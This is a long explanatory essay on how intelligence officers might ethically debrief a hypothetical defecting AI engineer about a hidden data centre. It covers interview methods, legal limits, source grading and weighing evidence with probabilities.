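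The questioning starts with free recall. An officer says something like "Describe the site from the first day you saw it" and then listens without interrupting, even through long silences. Open questions come first because a specific question can suggest an answer. If an officer asks how many of the 50,000 chips the army controls, the specialist learns that the agency believes there are 50,000 chips and suspects the army controls some of them.

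The interviewer asks probing questions to fill in who, what, where and, most usefully for intelligence, how the defector knows. A technically trained officer then goes over the same material in detail, perhaps by asking her to draw the network and label each link. This step comes late because an expert questioner is the most likely to suggest an answer unintentionally.

At the end of each session, the officers go through the record with her. If she corrects something, they should keep her first version next to the correction, since the change may later be informative. Under the Principles, she signs any written record, and she and her lawyer receive copies. An agency is unlikely to let a transcript containing secrets leave the building, but it could keep her copy in a safe that her lawyer can ask to open.

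The Principles also rule out "informal talks" that bypass the safeguards. In a guarded house, an officer can easily ask about the data centre over dinner, when nothing is recording. Nobody can ban talk about work for three months, so the officer should raise anything useful from these conversations at the next session and let her repeat it, correct it or leave it out.

Another rule forbids officials to question someone as a witness in order to avoid the protections a suspect has. If the specialist mentions that she copied her employer's code, she may have admitted a crime. The officials should stop, tell her so, and let her speak to her lawyer before they go on. This may delay the debriefing by an afternoon, but without the rule prosecutors could use a friendly debriefing to obtain a confession.

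### Keeping her words apart from the officers' inferences

A useful record separates what the specialist said, how she knows it, and what the officers conclude from it. The hypothetical engineer told officials that she had set up the network of a data centre with 50,000 chips. In free recall, she might say that she connected six of its ten 5,000-chip halls and knows about the other four only from a floor plan.

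Her first-hand knowledge then covers 30,000 chips. If only those are running, the earlier estimate for a 100-day training run falls from 1.7 × 10^26 operations to about 1.0 × 10^26. If an officer had written "source confirms 50,000 chips", a reader in another agency could not tell that she had first-hand knowledge of only 30,000.

Translation can also hide an inference. Mandarin verbs don't change for tense, so an interpreter may have to decide from context whether the engineer's colleagues were already training a model or only planning to. The agency should keep the original audio so that a second interpreter can check the translation. The Principles call for professional and independent interpreters, and a defector has an extra reason to want one, because an interpreter from a small émigré community may know her relatives. The defector should therefore be able to object to the agency's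 choice.

### What experiments show about questioning

Psychologists developed the cognitive interview in the 1980s for witnesses and have tested it more thoroughly than most other methods. The interviewer asks the person to picture the scene again, report everything, however trivial, and go through events in a different order or from another viewpoint.

*The cognitive interview*, a 1999 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones), covered 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 interviewees. Cognitive interviews increased the number of correct details recalled by 0.87 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in a cognitive interview recalled more correct details than about 81 percent of people in an ordinary one. Errors also rose by 0.28 standard deviations. Memon, Meissner and Fraser updated the analysis in 2010 and found a larger gain in correct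 details, about 1.2 standard deviations, and again a small rise in errors.

In the 1999 analysis, the share of correct details was about the same with the cognitive interview (85 percent) as without it (82 percent). At those rates, an ordinary interview that produced 100 details would give 82 correct and 18 wrong. A cognitive interview that produced 140 details would give 119 correct and 21 wrong, which is 37 more correct details and three more errors.

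Horry et al. (2020) reviewed research on a version that witnesses fill in alone. They suggest that the extra errors appear because people relax their standard for what to report. Officers can allow for this by asking the specialist how sure she is of each important detail.

Other experiments compare accusatory questioning, in which the interviewer presumes guilt and presses for a confession, with an information-gathering style that relies on rapport and open questions. Researchers typically tempt some students to cheat on a task, and an interviewer who doesn't know who cheated then questions them all. In the most recent pooled analysis, the odds of a false confession were about four times as high with accusatory methods, though the margin of error was wide. The information-gathering style did not clearly reduce true confessions.

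Debriefers seldom seek a confession, but a source may make a false technical claim to end the pressure or please the questioner, much as a suspect may confess falsely. Pressure can also yield very little information, as it did in the CIA's hostile questioning of Nosenko.

### Why a cooperative source should not get the Scharff technique

Hanns Scharff questioned Allied prisoners for the German air force during the Second World War. He chatted, seldom asked a direct question, acted as though he already knew everything, and let prisoners confirm or correct what he told them. In *Eliciting intelligence from sources*, the first scientific test of this technique, Pär Anders Granhag and colleagues gave 93 participants information about a planned terrorist attack and told them to reveal neither too much nor too little.

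Luke (2020), in *A meta‐analytic review of experimental tests of the interrogation technique*, pooled the existing experiments on the Scharff technique and found that it drew out more new information, made the interviewer seem better informed, and led people to underestimate how much they had revealed. The gain may be smaller in practice. Blue Line, a Canadian police magazine, described a study in which officers with and without Scharff training learned the same amount about a mock attack, though the trained officers were better at hiding what they wanted to know.

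The technique suits a reluctant prisoner better than a defector who has agreed to talk. If a specialist doesn't notice how much she is revealing, she can't decide which uses of her knowledge to allow. She would also discover the deception as soon as she read the transcript. The Méndez Principles go further and reject manipulation of any interviewee, including by partial truths.

Acting as though the agency knows everything also has a practical drawback, because a dishonest source can build on what the officers say. In a doctoral thesis, May (2017) studied both Scharff's technique and the strategic use of evidence, in which the interviewer plans when to reveal what they know. Officers can hold information back honestly if they tell the specialist at the start that they won't share everything.

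### From mock crimes to months of technical talk

Most of these findings come from people who took part in a staged event and answered questions about it once, with little at stake. A defecting engineer describes years of work over a period of months, while worrying about her family. No published experiment appears to test similar conditions.

Some results probably carry over better than others. The cognitive interview should help a defector remember events, such as a visit to a data hall or an argument in a meeting. Picturing a scene will do little to improve her account of general knowledge built up over years, such as how a cluster normally behaves when chips fail. A diagram and uninterrupted time may help more with that. The warning against leading questions should apply to experts too, since expertise doesn't protect anyone from suggestion about things they half remember.

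By the tenth week of a debriefing, the engineer knows which answers make the officers take notes, and a guess she has repeated five times may feel to her like a memory. The agency should therefore ask about the most important matters early and treat the first recording as the best evidence of what she knew on arrival.

Officers also have to limit the cognitive interview's instruction to report everything to topics they have already decided they may ask about. Asking an engineer to report everything about her laboratory sets no limit on the subject.

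### A hidden data centre and a faster training method

A question about a hidden data centre is easier to justify than one about a training method because the receiving state would use the answers differently. If the engineer reveals where the site is and which chips it holds, the government can watch it, prepare for what it might produce, or raise it in negotiations. Treaty inspectors would want the same facts. If she explains how her laboratory trains a model with half the usual computation, companies in the receiving state could start using the method within weeks.

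Keeping an undeclared site secret also mainly benefits the state hiding it, while keeping a method secret protects her colleagues' work.

This argument has limits, because a saboteur would also need to know a data centre's location. Officers can reasonably ask how much electricity the site uses, since that gives a rough check on the number of chips. Officers who ask which single cable would shut it down, or how many people work there at night, are preparing an attack in which her former colleagues could die. Only a grave and imminent danger from the site would justify such questions, and she should know why they are asking.

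An estimate of the threat also depends on how efficient the laboratory's training methods are, but analysts usually need to know how much the methods have improved more than how they work. If the engineer says that the laboratory now needs half the computation it needed a year ago for the same result, analysts can count her site's 1.7 × 10^26 operations as equivalent to 3.4 × 10^26 at last year's efficiency, without knowing how the laboratory made the improvement.

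A number is hard to check without the method behind it, and an engineer who builds networks may know it only from gossip. If a major decision depends on the number, a few government scientists could hear the method and report only whether the number is plausible. They would then know some of the method, which is a reason to choose scientists who don't build models.

Security officials have reasons to want wider questioning. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that leading AI models are starting to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. An article in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, argued after DeepSeek's rise that US intelligence should follow foreign technology even when it has no direct military effect. But a government can follow a technology without copying it, and Lohn's point is a stronger reason to ask what a model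 can do than to ask how to build one.

### Questions about named colleagues

Agencies ask defectors about colleagues to find insiders who might confirm the account, managers who might be responsible for abuses, and unhappy researchers who might be recruited next. The people named have not consented to any of this, and they could lose their jobs or their freedom if the list leaked.

Officers can often ask for a role instead of a name. They need to know that a senior manager overruled the testing team to judge whether the laboratory takes safety seriously, but they seldom need to know who the manager is. Roles give only partial protection. If a published report mentions a failed test that only four people knew about, investigators can narrow their search to those four.

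Asking a defector for names is easier to justify when the people named are smuggling chips, helping to imprison people or planning an attack. The agency should keep the names in a separate file and record who opens it. *Enhancing Safeguards for United States Signals Intelligence Activities* (Federal Register, 2022), an American executive order on intercepted communications, requires agencies to weigh the foreseeable consequences for "unintended third parties". The order doesn't apply to debriefings, but it offers a model because a colleague whom a defector names is in much the same position as a stranger whose message an agency happens to read.

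Officers shouldn't ask defectors about their colleagues' debts, affairs or illnesses, because the answers are mainly useful for finding people the agency can put under pressure.

### What to do with copied code and model weights

The hypothetical engineer arrived with a drive containing her laboratory's training code. The agency should copy the drive once, seal the original, and compute a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters even a single bit of the files. A court can later use the hash to check for tampering. Officers should open the copy only on a computer with no network connection, partly because a false defector could be carrying malicious software.

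The least intrusive use is to check a specific claim. An examiner could look for the settings that list the number of chips in each cluster and report only whether they match her account. Reading the whole program to find out how the laboratory trains its models would serve a different purpose and need separate approval.

The same problem is more serious with model weights. If an engineer brought the weights of an unreleased model, the receiving state could run it and measure how well it writes cyberattacks. The results would be better evidence of a threat than anything she could say. But the state could also use the model's answers to train its own model, a practice called distillation. A fair compromise would be to let a government testing body run a fixed list of tests and then delete its working copy, keeping a sealed copy only if a court may need it.

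American officials have condemned distillation by others. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the Trump administration plans to share intelligence about such campaigns with American AI companies. If the American government used a defector's stolen weights for distillation, it would be doing what it accuses China of. Its excuse would be even weaker, because the American developers had offered their models to customers, while the defector's laboratory had not released its model.

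### Trade secret law and a later job

A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under the US Code's *Economic espionage* provision, enacted in 1996, anyone who steals, copies or knowingly receives a trade secret to benefit a foreign government faces up to 15 years in prison. The provision would cover an American engineer who took code to Beijing but not a Chinese engineer who brought code to Washington, because the government that benefits in the second case is not a foreign one.

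A second offence carries up to ten years in prison. It covers people who take or knowingly receive a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, if they know this will harm the owner. An American laboratory that accepted the engineer's code could therefore be committing this offence.

Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions*, the act does not prohibit "any otherwise lawful activity" by American federal, state or local bodies, or give anyone a right to sue over such activity. This exemption probably protects officers who listen to the engineer. But it covers only activity that is already lawful, so it gives them no new powers, and it would be hard to extend to a company that received the secret from them.

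Trade secret law gives the engineer immunity if she discloses a secret to an official in confidence, solely to report or help investigate a suspected breach of the law. What she knows about smuggled chips could qualify, though an opposing lawyer might argue that she disclosed it partly to gain asylum. A faster training method breaks no law, so the immunity would not cover disclosing it. According to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises federal law, the immunity also doesn't excuse breaking into a system to get the material.

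Her legal risk grows if she later joins an AI laboratory. Since 2016, trade secret owners have been able to use US federal courts to sue both the person who took a secret and a company that used it knowing where it came from. In *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024), the federal appeals court in Chicago let Motorola recover damages even for sales outside the United States. Hytera, a Chinese radio maker, had hired engineers who brought thousands of Motorola's files with them, and promoted the resulting products at American trade shows.

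The statute doesn't limit this right to American owners, so the engineer's former employer could also sue. It might hesitate, since it would have to describe the secret to an American judge. The engineer can lawfully use her general skill at building networks, but courts often disagree about what counts as skill and what counts as a secret. The safest course is for her to bring no files and to work on something different for the first year, after which much of what she knows about training will be out of date.

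### The American rule against spying for companies

American officials have long said they spy for national security, not to help companies compete. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, denied that agencies steal foreign trade secrets for American companies or give those companies intelligence to raise their profits. Business Insider printed his statement, which refers to "foreign intelligence capabilities" in general and so seems to include human sources. The Intercept (2014) published a secret 2009 report from the same office that discussed doing what he had denied. The office replied that the report did not describe its policy.

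The formal rule is narrower than Clapper's statement. The executive order on intercepted communications bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a commercial advantage, but lets them do so to protect national security. The order covers only signals intelligence, so it doesn't apply to questioning defectors. Officers who question defectors are following a stated policy that, as far as the public record shows, no binding rule supports.

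Even the formal rule is fragile. Agencies were still applying the order in September 2025, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Review of Policies and Procedures Implementing Enhanced Safeguards for U.S. Signals Intelligence* (2025), but a president can revoke it with a signature. Lawfare has called the oversight board shaky, and Tech Policy Press reported in 2026 that European officials worry Washington's commitments are less solid than they were.

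The exception for national security may weaken the rule more than revocation would. A government that believes any lead in AI protects the country can describe almost any training method as a security matter. An agency could guard against this by asking whether it would still want the information if it could not share it with any company. It plainly would want the location of a data centre, but it usually would not want a recipe that only a company could use.

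Other states set different limits. British law lets MI6, the foreign intelligence service, act in the interests of the country's economic well-being as well as its security. The United States has applied its own distinction to China. The Center for a New American Security (2018), a Washington think tank, treated Chinese spying on the US government as ordinary statecraft but argued that Washington should punish the theft of secrets for Chinese companies. An American agency that passed a defector's methods to a laboratory in California could no longer rely on that argument.

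The agency can still warn a company that someone is attacking it. Government Executive (2026) reported that a June 2026 memo from the president told agencies to work with industry to secure advanced AI. If the engineer knows that her laboratory copied an American model by querying it millions of times, the agency can tell the company how the attack worked without revealing how the laboratory trains its own systems.

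### Company experts in the room

Few intelligence officers could follow an engineer's account of how 50,000 chips exchange data. Many of the people who could follow it work for AI companies. Feith, a former US national security official, testified that much of the most sensitive technology has moved from government laboratories to private companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memo to the President for Intelligence* (2025) recommended that government comparisons of American and foreign technology draw on companies' knowledge. For a debriefing, an agency might invite a company engineer to interpret technical detail.

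A confidentiality agreement cannot make the visitor forget what he hears. Suppose he has signed one and means to keep it. He hears that the rival laboratory tried a certain method for three months and gave it up, and the following week his own team proposes the same method. He can argue against it without giving his real reason, or say nothing and let the company waste the money.

An industry expert's presence could also distort the debriefing. He may ask about problems that interest his employer. The specialist may try to impress him because she wants a job at his company. When the agency asks how far ahead the rival is, he may know that an alarming answer would help his company win contracts or avoid regulation. The field is also small enough that he might recognise her.

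An agency should look for technical help first among its own engineers, then at government research laboratories, then among academics without company ties, who are scarce in AI. If only company staff have the knowledge, the agency can send them a written question about one narrow point, without the transcript or any hint of who the source is. A network equipment specialist from a company that doesn't train models would often know enough. The agency can also put the same question to a second expert with a different employer, record every question either expert proposes, and let the defector refuse to have either expert in the room.

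A written exchange is slower and loses the follow-up questions that expose misunderstandings. For most technical points, a delay of a few days is acceptable. If the agency expects more than one such defector, it would do better to hire its own AI engineers, even at salaries far above those in the rest of the civil service.

### Ten questions for the hypothetical engineer

In the invented case, the officers might sort their questions like this before the first session.

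| Question | Decision | Reason or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the data centre, and which halls did you see yourself? | Ask | Helps to judge a threat and gives nobody a new capability |
| Which chips does it use, and how many were running when you left? | Ask | Corrects the estimate of what the site could train |
| Which companies supplied the chips? | Ask | May reveal smuggling, which the law protects her for reporting |
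| Which safety tests did the laboratory run, and did anyone overrule the results? | Ask | Bears on danger to the public, and roles will do instead of names |
| How much power does the site use? | Ask with limits | The amount only, with no questions about how to cut it off |
| How much less computation does the laboratory need than a year ago? | Ask with limits | A number and how she knows it, without the method |
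| Do the settings in the copied code match your account of the site? | Ask with limits | A government examiner checks those settings and nothing else |
| What mixture of data does the laboratory train on, and in what order? | Do not ask | Its main use would be to improve the receiving state's own AI |
| Which of your colleagues are in debt or unhappy at home? | Do not ask | Prepares pressure on people who have done nothing |
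| Could a friend at the laboratory send you more files? | Do not ask | Endangers the friend and asks for a further theft |

New evidence could move a question from one row to another. If the engineer reported that the laboratory was training a model on the genomes of dangerous viruses, the officers would have good reason to ask about that part of the data, but still not about the rest.

She may also volunteer information. If she begins to explain the data mixture because she is proud of it, the officer should interrupt, explain why, and seal that part of the recording. The officers can listen if she wants to share a safety technique, such as a better way to stop a model from deceiving its operators. They should still ask her lawyer how she could publish it lawfully, because a method that makes AI safer does more good if every laboratory can use it.

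## Testing whether the account is true

An honest defector can still be wrong because she saw only one corner of a project, misunderstood it, or left before it changed. A planted agent can also bring accurate information, because true details make false ones easier to believe. Officers who check an account therefore have to find out whether the defector is genuine, whether she had access to what she describes, whether she understood it, and whether her account is still accurate.

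Even if the hypothetical engineer is who she claims to be, her access to the data centre was incomplete, because she connected only six of its ten halls. She may also have misunderstood the site's purpose, since her employer might want it for running finished models for customers rather than training a new one. Training one large model requires very fast links between thousands of chips, which a site that only answers customers' queries seldom needs. An expert could therefore learn more about the site's purpose from the cables she installed than from her opinion of it.

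### How AI knowledge ages

Most weapons knowledge stays useful for years, because plutonium's behavior doesn't change and an air force may use the same radar for decades. AI methods change much faster. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same chips could do about 2.8 times as much after a year (2^(12/8)). Even if the engineer's figure for her laboratory's efficiency was correct when she gave it, analysts who still used it 12 months later would badly underestimate what the site could produce.

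The number of working chips could also change within months, and her employer could start, finish or cancel a training run within weeks.

Her defection also makes some of her information out of date. Once her employer notices that she has gone, it can move the training run to another site or switch the halls off for a while. If satellite images show a cold building in March, she may still have told the truth about what she saw in January.

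Officers should therefore record when she last saw each thing she describes, and set a date after which nobody should rely on the claim without a fresh check. The location might stay reliable for two years, the chip count for six months, and the planned training run for six weeks. These periods are guesses, but even a rough date would stop an analyst from quoting an old chip count as if it were current. Officers should first check the claims that are both important and about to expire.

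### Five ways to look for deception

Richards Heuer's *Nosenko* (1987), an article for the CIA's in-house journal, described five ways to judge whether a source is part of a deception. Heuer had followed the dispute over Yuri Nosenko, the KGB defector whom the CIA confined, and at first believed Nosenko was a plant, but later changed his mind. He found that officers' professional backgrounds influenced which approach they used, and that the approach largely determined what evidence they looked for.

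In the motive approach, officers ask what the home state would gain by sending a false defector and whether it had the means. In the engineer's case, it might want to look stronger than it is, draw attention away from another site, or place someone near American laboratories. The last is easy to believe. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. But a motive only shows what could have happened. Heuer pointed out that most people have the motive, opportunity and means to cheat on their taxes but don't. Officers would also need evidence that the home state regularly sends false defectors, and there is no public record of one from an AI laboratory.

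Counterintelligence officers more often look for anomalies, meaning gaps and contradictions in the story. An obvious one in the invented engineer's story is that she worked on a secret site in a state that may restrict travel by AI staff, yet she went to a foreign conference with her husband, her child and a copy of the training code. Someone may have let her go on purpose, or her manager may have wanted a speaker at the conference and nobody checked her bag. Heuer thought officers who use this approach underrate accidents, bad translation and poor questioning, and overrate how well outsiders know what is normal in a rival's organisation. Defection is itself abnormal, so every genuine case will also have something odd in it.

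An anomaly is useful evidence of deception only if it is more likely in a false story than in a true one. Nosenko gave three different dates for joining the KGB, and his interrogators held this against him. Heuer argued that this did not fit a planted agent well, because the KGB would have made sure its agent knew such a basic date. If the engineer can't remember which month she started work on the data centre, officers should not treat that as a sign of deception.

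In the litmus test, officers compare the new account with something they already believe. For example, another engineer from the same laboratory, whose reports have proved accurate, might say that the laboratory has no site of the size the defector describes. The test is quick and can be decisive, but only if the existing belief is correct. In Nosenko's case, officers tested his account against the theory of a vast Soviet deception, which was wrong. An agency that has told its government for two years that the rival has no undeclared data centres would be tempted to make the same mistake with the defecting engineer.

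In the cost accounting approach, an assessor estimates what the home state would lose if the information were true. Revealing a real data centre with 50,000 chips would be a serious loss, which counts in the engineer's favour. This approach led to the right answer about Nosenko, whose information helped the FBI to open at least nine new cases after a friendlier officer questioned him again. Its weakness is that outsiders don't know how much a rival would sacrifice, and a state might accept an enormous loss when the stakes are highest. A small loss also proves nothing, because honest people sometimes know little of value. The loss is even harder to estimate with AI because some information ages quickly. A state loses little from giving up training code that will be obsolete in six months, however impressive it looks when the engineer hands it over, but still loses a lot if she reveals the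 location of a working site.

Heuer's last approach is the predictive test, which he thought agencies should use more. Before they look, officers write down what they expect to see if the source is honest and what they expect if she is false. If the engineer is honest, thermal images over the next month should show heat from at least six halls. If the home state sent her to get inside an American laboratory, she might steer conversations towards a job there and lose interest when officers offer her one elsewhere. Written predictions make it harder to explain away a bad result. But the test only works for events officers can still observe, and the home state may change its behaviour once she has gone. An honest defector might also want to work for a leading laboratory, so the prediction about jobs is a poor test unless officers have other reasons for suspicion.

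Heuer concluded that a full analysis needs all five approaches. For the engineer, the most useful seem to be assessing what the rival state would lose by revealing the site and testing predictions about the site's heat, because both depend on facts outside her story. The anomalies are better used as questions to ask her than as a verdict.

### Polygraphs

A polygraph records a person's breathing, pulse and sweating while she answers questions. It measures arousal, which can come from lying or from a truthful person's fear of not being believed.

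The main review of the evidence is still *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, which the US National Research Council published in 2003. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident could separate lies from truth much better than chance but far from perfectly, and that general screening was probably less accurate. The council gave the example of a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. Adjusting it so that only 39 loyal employees failed would let eight spies pass.

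For illustration, if ten of every 100 defectors like the engineer were plants, eight of the ten would fail at the first setting, along with about 14 of the 90 who are genuine. Someone who failed would have about a 36 percent chance of being a plant, so she would probably be genuine.

A pass would reduce the chance to under 3 percent on the same figures, but this is too optimistic because an intelligence service could train its agent for the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two of the agency's polygraphs while he was spying for Moscow.

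Later research has not settled the matter. In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed research published since the council's report and found no reason to change its conclusions. Charles Honts and colleagues pooled the available studies in 2021 and were more favourable. Part of the difficulty is that experiments can't easily reproduce the stakes. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) noted that lying in a laboratory neither benefits the liar nor clearly harms anyone else. A defector, by contrast, may expect to lose her new home if she fails.

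Other lie-detection devices are even less well supported. A speaker quoted by the National Academies said that American intelligence agencies have mostly avoided machines meant to detect lies from stress in the voice, because no evidence supports their accuracy.

If officers use a polygraph at all, they should treat the result as a reason to ask more questions. They should never use the machine to frighten her, as the CIA did with Nosenko, because fear would ruin the measurement. If other evidence already shows that the data centre exists, a failed test does not change that.

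### Technical tests of an insider's claims

AI specialists make many claims that officers can check without judging anyone's character. More precise claims allow better checks. Before Nosenko defected, another defector had told the CIA in general terms that the American embassy in Moscow was bugged. Heuer recounted that Nosenko said which offices had microphones and where, and that technicians who tore out the walls found 52 microphones, 47 of them still working.

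Electricity is an obvious place to begin. An Nvidia H100 chip uses about 700 watts, or roughly 1.4 kilowatts once its share of the servers, network and cooling is included. Fifty thousand of them would need

50,000 × 1.4 kilowatts = 70 megawatts,

while the 30,000 in the six halls that she connected would need 42. Satellite images of transformers and cooling equipment show how much power a site could use. Thermal images give a rough idea of how much it does use. But other kinds of data centre also run hot.

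Officers can also ask about breakdowns. Meta reported in 2024 that a training run on 16,384 H100 chips had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. If failures rise in line with the number of chips, a run on 50,000 would stop about 24 times a day. An engineer who said that her cluster had run for a week without trouble would need to explain how. She might cite better hardware or software that keeps a run going when chips fail, and a technical expert could judge whether her explanation made sense.

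Someone inventing an account could look up Meta's figures, so the most revealing questions are about routine problems that nobody publishes. A defector who spent a year connecting a data centre will remember which switches arrived faulty, who argued about the cable trays, and what she did when a software update disabled half a hall. Officers should include a few questions whose answers they already know from another source, without telling the defector which ones. One wrong answer means little, but someone who knows the theory and can't describe any of the problems probably did not do the job.

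Serial numbers may be the best evidence. If the defector noted or photographed the labels on network equipment, the manufacturer could say where it shipped that equipment. A match would support her account of the equipment, though the shipping record might lead only to a middleman's warehouse. The agency should mix her serial numbers with many unrelated ones in its request, so that the manufacturer can't work out which site the agency is interested in.

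The copied code is weaker evidence than it appears. Its settings might describe a cluster of 50,000 chips, but anyone can type that number into a file. The dates in its history are also easy to forge, and AI systems can now write a large, plausible program with little effort. The code is stronger evidence if it matches something the home state could not easily arrange, such as the delivery records for the equipment.

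If her laboratory releases models to the public, officers could also ask her what the next one will do well, where it will fail and roughly when it will appear, and seal her answers until it comes out. A vague forecast of better performance would prove nothing, but a correct description of an odd failure that no outsider had noticed would be good evidence that she knew the model, though not that she knew anything about the data centre.

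### Grading sources and information

Intelligence agencies in NATO and elsewhere use a two-part grade, developed by the British navy during the Second World War, to tell distant readers how good a report is. A letter rates the source's past reliability, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable, with F if nobody can judge. A number rates the information itself, from 1 if other sources confirm it to 5 if it seems improbable, with 6 if nobody can judge. An officer should choose the letter and the number separately, because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour.

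This system is of limited use for grading defectors' reports. The engineer has never reported before, so her letter is F. Nothing is yet known about the site, so its number is 6. F6 is accurate, but it gives the reader no guidance on what may be the most important report of the year. Officers should at least grade her claims separately. Once thermal images support what she says about the six halls, that claim might deserve a 2, while the hearsay about a planned model stays at 6.

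In practice, people don't choose the letter and number independently. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) described an earlier Army exercise in which 87 percent of the graded reports had a letter and number of matching rank, such as A1 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 74 percent. Officers probably used B2 as a safe grade, favourable enough to pass on a report and cautious enough to excuse it later, though perhaps most of those reports really were good.

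Samet then asked 37 Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course what the grades meant. Only ten treated the letter and number as independent. For a report from a "fairly reliable" source, some put the chance of its being true at 40 percent and others at 80 percent. For "not usually reliable", the answers ranged from 15 to 70 percent. Each captain's answers were fairly consistent over two weeks, so the variation was mostly between captains. If a debriefer writes "fairly reliable" to mean 40 percent, an analyst could read it as 80 percent.

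More recent experiments by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found a further problem, that the wording of a question could reverse how analysts ranked two grades. They showed pairs of grades to 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. When the analysts judged how accurate a report was likely to be, they rated E1, confirmed information from an unreliable source, above A5, improbable information from a reliable one. When they judged how trustworthy the same information was, they preferred A5.

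Kelly and colleagues also asked people to make the same judgements twice. An earlier experiment had suggested that people become less consistent when the letter and number conflict, but this result seems to have come largely from the scoring rule. With a different rule, people were most consistent when the two were moderately far apart. Either way, a sentence explaining how the engineer knows something is more useful to the reader than a code.

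Samet proposed replacing the grades with a single probability that a report is true. This would remove the confusion over words, but it would hide whether the doubt came from the source or from the claim. An agency could give the probability and the reasons together.

### What American standards require

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, sets the rules for written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (*ICD 203*). Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources. They may need to cover factors such as a source's access, motivation, possible bias and expertise, possible deception, and the "age and continued currency of information". These match the four questions about a defector quite closely, although the directive applies to every kind of source.

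The standards date from 2007, and the director approved a revised version in January 2015, according to ODNI's *Objectivity*. They were partly a response to the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which expressed confidence in its judgements without defining the terms it used. The National Intelligence University reports that Congress ordered reviews in 2004 of whether analysts properly expressed uncertainty. Analysts must now state how confident they are in a judgement and why.

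Analysis that meets the standards can still be wrong. Controlled experiments have also found limits to how reliably reviewers can apply the standards. Riehle (2025), in *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?*, compared three tests that agencies use: whether analysis met the standards, whether it proved accurate, and whether it influenced a decision. He found all three imperfect. A report on the engineer could describe her access and motives properly and still be wrong about the data centre. But a reader who knows that the figure of four halls comes from a floor plan can more easily notice the mistake.

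### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for how much a piece of evidence should change someone's belief in a claim. It is simplest to use with odds, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio, and the probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

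The numbers in this example are invented. Before the engineer arrived, analysts put the chance that a hidden data centre existed at 10 percent. They think someone in her position would report one 60 percent of the time if it existed, and 10 percent of the time if it did not, through error, exaggeration or deceit. Her report therefore has a likelihood ratio of six.

Then a friendly foreign intelligence service reports the same site, but its information turns out to have come from her, through a friend she spoke to at the conference. Analysts also obtain data on local electricity use. These data did not come from her, and they are four times as likely if the site exists as if it doesn't.

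| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/9 | 10% |
| Her report | 1/9 × 6 = 2/3 | 40% |
| Her report and the second service's, counted correctly | 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 | 40% |
| Her report and the second service's, wrongly counted as independent | 2/3 × 6 = 4 | 80% |
| Her report and the electricity data | 2/3 × 4 = 8/3 | 73% |

The second service's report adds no evidence because it would have arrived whether or not she was right. Treating it as new evidence would raise the probability from 40 to 80 percent, which is more than the independent electricity data can justify. Treating all three pieces of evidence as independent would give 94 percent.

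This mistake is hard to spot because agencies hide their sources even from allies. The analysts should ask the other service when its source learned of the site and whether that person had any contact with the engineer. They should also compare the errors in the two reports. If both put a hall on the wrong side of the road, the reports probably have the same origin. In 1975, Samet raised the related question of what a grade of "confirmed" means when a few sources repeat the same improbable story.

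When two accounts partly share an origin, the second would add some support, but less than an independent account would. For example, a second engineer might have seen two of the halls in person and heard about the rest from the first engineer.

The result depends heavily on how often someone would make a false report. If analysts put this chance at 20 percent instead of 10, perhaps because she hoped a dramatic story would help her family, the likelihood ratio would fall from six to three. Her report would then raise the probability to only 25 percent, and the electricity data would raise it to 57 percent. Discussing this estimate for half an hour might be more useful than spending another week looking for contradictions in her life story.

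Evidence can also count against her. The electricity data could have a ratio of four because heavy use would appear 80 percent of the time if the site existed and 20 percent of the time if it did not. If analysts found no heavy use, the ratio would be 20/80, or one quarter, and the probability would fall from 40 to 14 percent. A late check would be a weaker test of what was true when she left, because her employer might already have switched the site off. If heavy use would therefore appear only 40 percent of the time even if she had told the truth, finding none would reduce the probability only to 33 percent.

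Analysts don't usually work this way. Heuer also invented a well-known alternative, the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which analysts list the possible explanations and favour the one with the least evidence against it. Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the technique gives no guidance on how to revise earlier beliefs, so an analyst may forget how unlikely a hidden site was to begin with. Karvetski and Mandel (2023), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested it with evidence of varying reliability and found that people who used it did no better than those who used no technique. Both groups changed their estimates less than Bayes' rule required.

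Nobody knows whether the right ratio is six, four or ten, so giving the answer to a decimal place would be absurd. The calculation is still useful because an analyst who says "probably" has also made assumptions about these numbers, and colleagues can't challenge those assumptions until she writes them down.

### Rejecting an honest source and accepting a planted one

An agency can accept a plant or reject an honest defector, and precautions against one mistake tend to make the other more likely. If officers turn away everyone with a strange story, they will rarely accept a plant but will reject many honest people. If they believe everyone who brings something valuable, a rival can get a plant accepted by sending them with something valuable that it can spare.

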